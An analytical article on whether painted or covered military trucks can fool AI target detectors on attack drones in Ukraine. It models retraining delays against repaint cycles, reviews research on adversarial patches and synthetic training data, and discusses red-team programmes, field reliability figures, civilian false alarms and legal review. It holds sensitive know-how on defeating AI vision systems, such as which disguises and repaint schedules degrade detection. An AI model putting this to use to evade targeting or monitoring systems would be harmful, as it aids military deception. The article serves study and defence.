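Schuyler Moore, the former US Central Command technology chief, worried about the same cycle in 2024. Newdick cites this as a general risk whenever a new pattern arrives, but in the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore was complaining specifically about models updated perhaps twice a year. At that pace, each new disguise leaves the command "spending inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain". Moore's remedy was to let the analysts who notice a change label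 new pictures and retrain the model themselves.

Central Command wanted tools that could produce a custom vision model in seven days or less, according to DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. Even that target may be too slow. At the CSIS event where this goal was discussed, the moderator, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models have to change every week because Russian tactics do.

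### A simple model of the delay

Let $R$ be the number of days between the first appearance of a disguise and the arrival of an updated model on the drones:

$$R = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{collect}} + t_{\text{train}} + t_{\text{install}}$$

If crews keep each disguise for $L$ days before changing it, the share of time in which the model is behind is:

$$f = \min\left(1, \frac{R}{L}\right)$$

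All inputs from here on are illustrative. Suppose developers take 5 days to notice a new pattern, 10 to collect pictures, 2 to train and test, and 4 to install the update, so $R$ is 21 days. If crews keep each pattern for 90 days, the installed model is out of date for 21/90, or 23 per cent, of the time. If they change it every 14 days, the model is always out of date, because each update arrives a week after crews have stopped using the pattern it covers.

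The average loss in detection across all trucks also depends on $p$, the share of trucks that wear the disguise, and $\Delta$, the drop in the detection rate for those trucks before the update:

$$\text{loss} = p\,\Delta f$$

In the table, the detector finds 80 per cent of plain trucks and 50 per cent of newly painted ones. One truck in five is newly painted.

| Update delay | Pattern kept for | Time behind | Painted trucks found, on average | All trucks found, on average |
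|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 21 days | 90 days | 23% | 73% | 78.6% |
| 21 days | 14 days | 100% | 50% | 74% |
| 7 days | 14 days | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 100% | 50% | 74% |

The last row is Moore's case, in which the developers' work achieves nothing. Shortening the delay from 180 days to 100 wouldn't change that, because retraining helps only when the delay is shorter than the life of the pattern. With a 21-day delay, crews who repaint a truck every 14 days protect it no better than if they repainted it every 21, and they use 50% more paint. If tactics really did change weekly, a seven-day update would always leave the model behind.

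The calculation above assumes $R$ is fixed, but developers need longer to collect images of a rare disguise. Suppose they need 100 passes over painted trucks and their drones film 50 trucks a day. Collection takes the 10 days assumed above if one truck in five is painted, but 100 days if only one in fifty is. $R$ then grows to 111 days, so a pattern kept for 90 days is dropped before the updated model is in use. Each painted truck gets the full 30-point reduction in detection throughout, instead of an average of 7 points. An army might therefore do better to paint only its fuel tankers.

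### Does a model trained on many patterns recognise new ones?

The model also relies on the assumption that each new pattern is as effective as the last. If training on earlier patterns carries over to new ones, $\Delta$ shrinks, and a new disguise is less effective even before developers have seen any pictures of it.

The most relevant experiment is in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), by Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, nets or multispectral covers. Its mean average precision, which averages precision across vehicle types and penalises badly placed boxes, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100.

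They then used an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs. The detector never trained on real camouflaged vehicles, yet its score on the camouflaged test set rose to 69.9, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. Its score on ordinary vehicles did not fall. Even crude black bars laid across the training photographs raised the camouflage score to 62.6, apparently because they taught the detector to recognise partly hidden vehicles.

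This weakens Humphreys's estimate as a measure of delay. The researchers used about a thousand edited images, so a detector may well need that many pictures, but nobody had to film a thousand camouflaged vehicles. A developer could start with one roadside photograph of a zebra truck and edit its pattern onto the trucks in an existing image archive. If that cut the collecting time from 10 days to 1, $R$ would fall from 21 days to 12, and the model would be out of date for 13 per cent of the time that a 90-day pattern was in use, or 86 per cent for a 14-day pattern.

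The method depends on the generator producing realistic pictures of the disguise. Without extra training, it imitated foliage and nets well, but its multispectral covers were unconvincing, and the detector's score on real multispectral covers dropped from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers fine-tuned the generator on 14 pairs of pictures, the score rose to between 76.5 and 79.8, depending on the mix of training images. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) reports related work on generating pictures of military vehicles. According to Stein and colleagues, as few as 8 real images of each vehicle type were enough for that work.

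Stein and colleagues' test was easier than a drone's task in one respect. The vehicles were plainly visible in close-ups taken from the ground, and the main difficulty was telling a Leopard tank from an M1A2, whereas a Hornet has to notice a truck that is a few dozen pixels long at best. The researchers also told the generator which kinds of camouflage to add, so apart from the black bars, the experiment shows how well a developer can prepare for a disguise that someone has already thought of.

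Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review the wider research. Several studies found that varying the lighting, texture and background of synthetic pictures at random helped more than making them realistic, and that a few real pictures added a lot. But the review finds no assurance that a wider training distribution will cover what a detector meets in use, since developers can't foresee every variation. (The two papers share authors, so they are not fully independent.)

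### Training against the worst pattern

Adversarial training goes further than random variation. A program searches for patterns that fool the current model, adds them to the training images with correct labels, and repeats the process as the model improves. In simplified form, the aim is:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{T \in P}\; E(\theta, T)$$

$E$ is the average error of a model with parameters $\theta$ on vehicles with pattern $T$, and $P$ is the set of patterns that the program may try. The search picks the pattern in $P$ that causes the most error, and training then adjusts the model to reduce that error. This does not prepare the model for patterns outside $P$. For example, if $P$ contains only square patches on roofs, the training does not cover a truck covered in swirls.

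*IPG* (2025) warns that the patches used in training tend to have particular shapes and positions, so a model may become robust only to patches it has seen. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which studies models that detect such patches, reports that ordinary image variation and added noise don't easily make those models robust to unfamiliar patches.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly measured how retraining affects performance on unseen patterns, though with pictures of people. They retrained three defences that detect the adversarial pattern itself, using a collection built from 94 types of patch, and left two types out of the training set. All three defences improved on both excluded types. In the best case, average precision for people rose from 4 to 71, and in the worst, only from 18 to 22. The other four results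 improved by 21 to 30 points. The strongest defence scored 85 to 86 on types it had trained on and 71 to 73 on the two it hadn't. Some of that gap may be because the excluded types were harder.

Varied training therefore helps against new patterns, at least computed ones. Two things limit how far this applies to trucks. Many such defences find the pattern and blank it out, which works for a patch on a shirt but would blank out the whole truck if it were painted all over. The test patterns were also fixed, whereas an opponent who knows the defence can design around it. When Zheng and colleagues recalculated patterns to do this, the new patterns got past many of the defences. PAD, one of the defences that held up well, needs about 30 seconds per image, longer than a Hornet's entire final approach.

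### Looking at shape instead of paint

A detector that recognised trucks by their outline rather than their surface patterns would make most paint useless, and developers can push a model in that direction. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which adversarial training made an image classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) reports a similar shift in most of its evaluations of models for near-infrared road scenes. The models trained on synthetic pictures started out relying on shape noticeably less than those trained on real ones, which is a drawback for anyone planning to retrain on generated images.

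*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the widely held view that image models depend on texture, so it is less clear that texture was the problem.

Crews can also change a vehicle's shape. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that patterns simple enough to apply in practice worked less well than unrestricted ones, but that combining them with changes to the vehicle's outline made them about as effective. Similarly, Stein and colleagues found that foliage and nets, which break up the outline, reduced their detector's performance far more than multispectral covers, which mostly change the surface. If that also holds from the air, boards and branches would stay effective longer than stripes against a detector that relies on shape.

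A detector that disregards paint may also have trouble telling an army truck from a civilian one of the same make. Green paint and a "Z" are surface features too, so Geert De Cubber's point that a military model has to stay narrow applies here. Stein and colleagues found no drop in performance on ordinary pictures, but those pictures were of military vehicles, so the scores don't measure whether the detector would start mistaking delivery lorries for military ones.

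### Can crews repaint faster than developers retrain?

Moore told DefenseScoop that the problem is urgent because throwing tyres on an aircraft takes less time than training a model. Tyres, tarpaulins and nets come off as quickly as they go on. Paint takes longer to apply, and a fleet takes much longer to disguise than a single truck.

Suppose an army has 1,000 trucks and can paint 10 a day. The enemy sees the new pattern when the first painted truck goes out, and deploys an updated model 21 days later, when the army has painted 210 trucks. The pattern no longer works by the time the other 790 are painted. The army gets about 2,200 truck-days of protection (a truck-day is one truck protected for one day). It would get 21,000 if all 1,000 painted trucks first went out on the same day.

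Software updates also reach some drones late, because they are still in crates. But a developer makes the new model once and copies it, while every truck has to be painted separately. Across a whole fleet, the developer is probably faster, unless crews stop using a common pattern.

### Endless patterns or an ever-larger training set

The best argument for the painters is that a crew can give every truck a different design at no extra cost, which leaves developers no single pattern to collect. Newdick notes that it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome "infinite" dazzle patterns. Developers have to prepare for every design, because the painters need only one that the model handles badly, and Hofmeijer and colleagues stress that developers can't be sure they have succeeded.

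The developers' best reply is that they don't have to solve each of a thousand designs separately, because at long range all of them reduce to coarse light and dark blocks. A model trained on fifty trucks disguised this way may learn to ignore the blocks. Each new design would then add to the training set and make the next one less effective.

Paint could even make a truck easier to detect if developers trained drones to look for it, as Newdick suggested. Suppose that after an update the detector finds 90 per cent of striped trucks, compared with 80 per cent of plain ones. In the 90-day example, a striped truck is 30 percentage points less likely to be detected than a plain one for 23 per cent of the time, and 10 points more likely for the other 77 per cent. On average, it is slightly easier to detect than if the crew had left it green. To come out ahead, the crew would have to change the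 pattern more often than every 84 days, without knowing when the drones had received their update.

The two views predict different trends in how far detection drops when a model is first run on a new pattern. Ukrainian developers could save the version in use when each new pattern appeared, run it on later footage of that pattern and of plain trucks on the same roads, and compare the drop with the number of patterns in that version's training data. Shrinking drops, such as 30, 22, 12 and 5 points for four successive patterns, would favour the developers' view, while steady drops, such as 30, 29, 31 and 28, would favour the painters'. The developers would also have to count false alarms on civilian vehicles, because a model that marked every truck on the road would show no drop.

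## How reliable are these models in the field, and how would anyone know?

Nobody outside the two armies can say how often a drone's detector finds a disguised vehicle, because no published figure separates disguised targets from ordinary ones. Most of the figures cover either how well a drone steers once a person has picked the target or a model's confidence score, neither of which measures how well the detector finds targets.

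### What the published figures measure

In CSIS's interviews, Ukrainian officers and manufacturers estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of drone strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Interviewees from several organisations agreed on these numbers, but they are estimates, not a count of strikes.

CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, but that holds only for units that start near 20 per cent. For units that start at 10 per cent, it would be seven or eight times. Highly skilled FPV pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent without such help, according to the same study, so their gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. If units gave the new modules to their better crews or used them on easier targets, the software would not account for all of the improvement.

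The 70 to 80 per cent figure is even less useful for judging disguises. CSIS describes last-mile navigation as taking over after the operator has confirmed the target, so the figure mostly reflects tracking and steering. A hit on a striped truck would count as a success even if the detector had missed the truck and only the pilot had noticed it, and a truck that neither noticed would be left out.

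Two newer figures, both from 2026, have limited relevance here. Merlin Hipp of Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. Hipp's demonstration showed a percentage above each pictured combat vehicle, lower for distant vehicles and as high as 90 for some near ones. Those appear to be confidence scores, and an overconfident model would show the same scores while being right less often than they suggest. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) gives success rates "as high as 95%" for interceptor drones with AI assistance. That is a best case, and the targets are other drones in the air.

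| Source | Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 70–80% of engagements succeed | Steering, usually to a target that a person chose | Number of attempts |
| CSIS | 1 km average recognition range in combat | Distance at which recognition is possible | How often it works at that distance |
| Ukraine's defence ministry | 70% of equipment detected | Software that helps analysts search video | False alarms |
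| Euromaidan Press | Over 80% certainty | A model's scores in its maker's demonstration | Share of correct answers |
| UNITED24 Media | Up to 95% success | AI-assisted interceptors | Average result |
| Rozouvan | More than 10,000 Hornets in three months | Use | Hits |

Users' accounts differ. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the software often missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though the model had trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, quoted a more enthusiastic speaker, who said the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a box on it when the pilot may not see it at all. Both may be right, since software could do well on a small truck on an open road and badly on a tank in a treeline. A single overall figure would hide that difference.

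In the best-known public comparison of people and software under different conditions, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in images, managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Those models are old by now, and training on winter footage may have fixed much of the problem, but nobody seems to have publicly repeated the comparison. CSIS still lists snow among the conditions that degrade drone sensors, and Euromaidan Press reported in 2026 that snow-covered terrain could confuse a model without enough training on different weather.

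### Why the combat record flatters the software

Armies choose which strike videos to publish, and those videos seldom show a vehicle that the software missed. ISW noticed that the Lancet footage showed the drones hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but not going after camouflaged targets. The software may have failed to recognise such targets, the operators may not have tried to hit them, or Russia may not have published the failures.

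One failure became public in a clip from late January 2024. A Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The drone had recognised the vehicle but lost its lock, and the clip doesn't show how often this happened.

Strikes without a video link are harder still to assess. UNITED24 Media relays an account that the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave to *New Scientist* of an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters were sent towards Russian positions with nobody able to watch or control them. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. An inspection like that can count hits, but it can't show which vehicles the drones flew past or whether they hit the truck because the model recognised it as a target.

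Operators also hide the software's mistakes by correcting them. Suppose a detector marks 50 of 100 disguised trucks and the operators spot 30 of the other 50 by eye. The crews find 80 per cent of the trucks, and their commander may well conclude that the software is good. If jamming then cuts the video link, the detection rate falls to 50 per cent even though the model hasn't changed.

Even an accurate success rate depends on which drones it includes. In another invented example, a unit launches 100 drones, 70 reach the road, 50 of those mark a truck and 40 hit one. The unit could report a success rate of 40 per cent per launch, 57 per cent per drone that arrived or 80 per cent per target marked, and the manufacturer would presumably prefer to quote the highest figure.

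Many of the detailed claims come from manufacturers. ZIR's makers told CSIS that the system locks on automatically from 1 kilometre away and hits with a precision of about 90 centimetres. According to ISW, another Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and had trouble homing in on moving targets. The second statement deserves more weight because it goes against the speaker's commercial interest, though it is now a year and a half old.

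### Are the models brittle, or are the attacks impractical?

Todd Humphreys's group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, says vision models are brittle, so even a cheap coat of paint can hide the features they depend on. This is consistent with how badly detectors perform from a new viewpoint, the reported Maven results in snow and the Ukrainian officer's complaint, but none of these measures how stripes affect a detector on a drone.

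*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An attacker needs to know a lot about the model, can't control the camera's angle or distance, and usually has simpler options.

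Their main physical evidence appears to come from the same desert trial with a Jeep that Hartnett and colleagues described separately, so the two publications count as one experiment. This account adds that the patterns on the real Jeep stopped distracting the models once the drone flew above roughly 100 feet (30 metres). Below that height, the patterns could make a model detect the Jeep as two objects, which would do little to protect the driver.

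Zhang and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on the trial. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle in 99 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find it once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for clever software to piece together a track. Over a Hornet's shortest estimated approach of 9 seconds, or 270 frames, the chance of at least one detection would be:

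$$1 - 0.99^{270} \approx 0.93$$

The researchers note that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If all the frames within each second succeeded or failed together, the drone would get 9 independent chances instead of 270, and the probability would drop to about 9 per cent. The argument is strong for a surveillance aircraft that watches a road for an hour but much weaker for an attack drone.

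The same goes for their point about size. They calculate that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field, but that is for sensors up to 250 kilometres away, and a Hornet gets much closer. However, a pattern that works only within 30 metres would start to help about one second before impact.

RAND's conclusion also covers only attempts to hide things, not decoys, and it doesn't show that the models can withstand crude changes. In a test on speaker-recognition software, carefully calculated interference reduced correct identification to 70 per cent, while slowing the recordings reduced it to 32 per cent. Cutting the sampling rate by only 10 per cent also made identification significantly worse, though a human listener wouldn't notice the change. Humphreys could cite this test as readily as RAND does, because a bucket of paint can be effective against a model even when a calculated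 pattern is impractical.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) repeats the warning that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but it cites Zhang and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support. It also says that hacking the computers around a model is often more practical than fooling the model, if the attacker can get into them. The printed-decal tests from September 2026 are better evidence for RAND's position, at least for patterns that cover only part of a vehicle.

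The main disagreement is about how long a disguise keeps working. Zhang and colleagues expect most disguises to fail soon after the other side discovers them, because retraining is easy. In their tests on radar images, simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 56. They estimate that a software update takes hours. They give no typical time for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck and on how often someone checks, and they concede that missed detections are hard to notice. A brittle model may keep missing trucks until someone notices, which is a nuisance if it takes a day but a serious problem if it takes two months.

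### Judging the whole system

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask whether the model itself is robust. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that organisations can manage the risk through the design of the surrounding system and procedures. On this view, the drone, its second camera, its operator and its next software update should be judged by whether they find the right target together. RUSI made a similar point to France 24 about the striped trucks, saying that the result depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms as well as on the paint. RAND's advice to combine several sensors fits this view too.

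A second sensor helps only if the software uses it properly. Zhang and colleagues examine the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep those records, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the crash. The software failed in how it combined detections, and testing the detectors alone might not have revealed this.

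The operator is also an uncertain safeguard. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. His claim is too strong for the Hornet, since published footage shows operators approving targets, but it is a fair concern when a crew supervises several drones and has a few seconds for each.

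Assessing the whole system is the right way to judge a weapon, but this approach has the least field evidence, because nobody has published a trial of a complete attack drone against disguised vehicles. It also offers the most reassurance about systems with plenty of backup. A cheap drone with one camera and no radio link has no second sensor or operator to catch its errors, so its robustness depends largely on the model, and Humphreys's worry applies fully.

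### How testers try to fool a model

A convincing test needs disguises the developers have never seen, because developers who choose their own will tend to test the ones they have already prepared for. Someone else should design a few, keep them secret until the model is final, and retire each one after use, since developers will adjust the next version to handle any disguise that worked against the last.

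The test also needs a plain tarpaulin of the same size as a control, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the truck. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 bare trucks, 70 when they are under a plain tarpaulin and 55 when they are under a patterned one. Covering the trucks accounts for 20 of the 35 extra misses, and the pattern accounts for the other 15.

The hardest trials use a red team, a group that tries to deceive the system as a real enemy would. The results depend on how much the team knows about the system. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simple model that sorted small photographs into categories with 73 per cent accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training images cut it to 18 per cent, so secrecy preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers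 caution that these results may not carry over to other models, and the attack made digital changes to the images that nobody could reproduce by painting a truck.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on the problem. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack, since existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. The programme produced a virtual test platform, a software toolbox, and a collection of images for studying how well physical patches fool detectors, all available to outside researchers.

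GARD was winding down in 2024, when the Pentagon requested no further money for it. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, called the new defences state of the art, but the programme's budget documents described current defences as brittle, partly because of weak testing methods. GARD's public results are mostly better tools for measuring robustness, and they include no evidence that a fielded weapon became harder to fool.

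Its successor in this area is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that nobody has practically demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. This lack of evidence supports neither alarm nor RAND's calm. Researchers had mostly worked in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

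DARPA's SABER program is meant to build a red team that attacks real vehicles. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" when an enemy could also target the sensors, data links or surroundings. The plan is four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles, nine against drones, and a short final stage to write up the lessons. The drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras, and the red team has to consider effects on multiple sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The organisers will vary how much the team knows about its target.

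So far there are contracts but no public results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems received $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the stages run from those dates, the drone exercises won't begin until 2027. They will involve rotary-wing aircraft, so the results may not apply directly to a small fixed-wing drone like the Hornet.

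The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends adding deliberate attacks on the AI to ordinary security testing, but accepts that testers can't cover every possibility. A passed test is evidence only about the disguises and conditions it included, and a crew can always improvise a new disguise, for example from plywood.

### What a false alarm means on a shared road

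All these figures concern missed targets more than false alarms. RFE/RL reports that Ukraine's drones have destroyed trucks on roads that military and civilian vehicles share. On such roads, a false alarm can kill a civilian driver. The danger depends on the traffic as much as on the model. The table uses invented rates for 1,000 vehicles on a road.

| Situation | Military vehicles reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Civilian share of reports |
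|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 military vehicles, 90% detected; 2% of civilian vehicles mistaken | 450 | 10 | 2% |
| 50 military vehicles, same model | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 50 disguised military vehicles, 50% detected | 25 | 19 | 43% |
| 50 plain military vehicles, after an update that doubles the false-alarm rate | 45 | 38 | 46% |

The first two rows show the same model, which looks safe near the front, where half the traffic is military, and dangerous on a highway far behind it. In the third row, soldiers have disguised their trucks, so a larger share of the vehicles the detector flags are civilian, even though it misidentifies no more civilian vehicles than before. If a drone attacks every vehicle the detector flags, with no operator to check, camouflage on army trucks shifts some of the risk to everyone else using the road.

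International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take feasible precautions, but it sets no acceptable error rate. A commander who relies on a detector needs some idea of how often the version now on the drone raises false alarms on the road where it will be used. An update can change that rate without any sign the commander can see.

### Can lawyers review a model that keeps changing?

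Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Its drafters in the 1970s had in mind weapons that stayed more or less as built. The article has no rule on whether a drone becomes a new weapon when its developers retrain the detector.

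A model that changes every few weeks may never be legally cleared in time to be useful if every update needs a full review, but without any further reviews, the model that lawyers approved may no longer be on any drone. A workable compromise would be to review the limits within which developers may change the model. Adding pictures of striped trucks to an existing class could then require only a set of tests, while adding a new class of target, or letting the drone attack without human approval, would require another legal review. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons already calls for something similar, with regression tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work.

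Ukraine has fewer written rules. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, but that the country has no official framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. CSIS found no legal definition of autonomy either. Countries are still negotiating at the United Nations and have no binding treaty. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there is clearly a need for clarity.

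To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model mistakes fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 independent civilian examples with no errors. If the model were updated every three weeks, collecting new examples for each version would mean gathering more than 140 a day. Reusing old recordings takes much less work, but developers gradually learn what is in them, so a pass becomes slightly less convincing with each reuse. Retraining a model to recognise a new disguise can also cause false alarms, so the civilian test is most needed when developers are in the greatest hurry.

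Delaying an update also makes the model less effective militarily. In the earlier example, where an update takes 21 days and a disguise lasts 90, an extra week of testing would raise the share of time that the model is out of date from 23 to 31 per cent. Developers could avoid most of this delay by running the civilian test automatically overnight, provided someone had already collected and labelled the footage.
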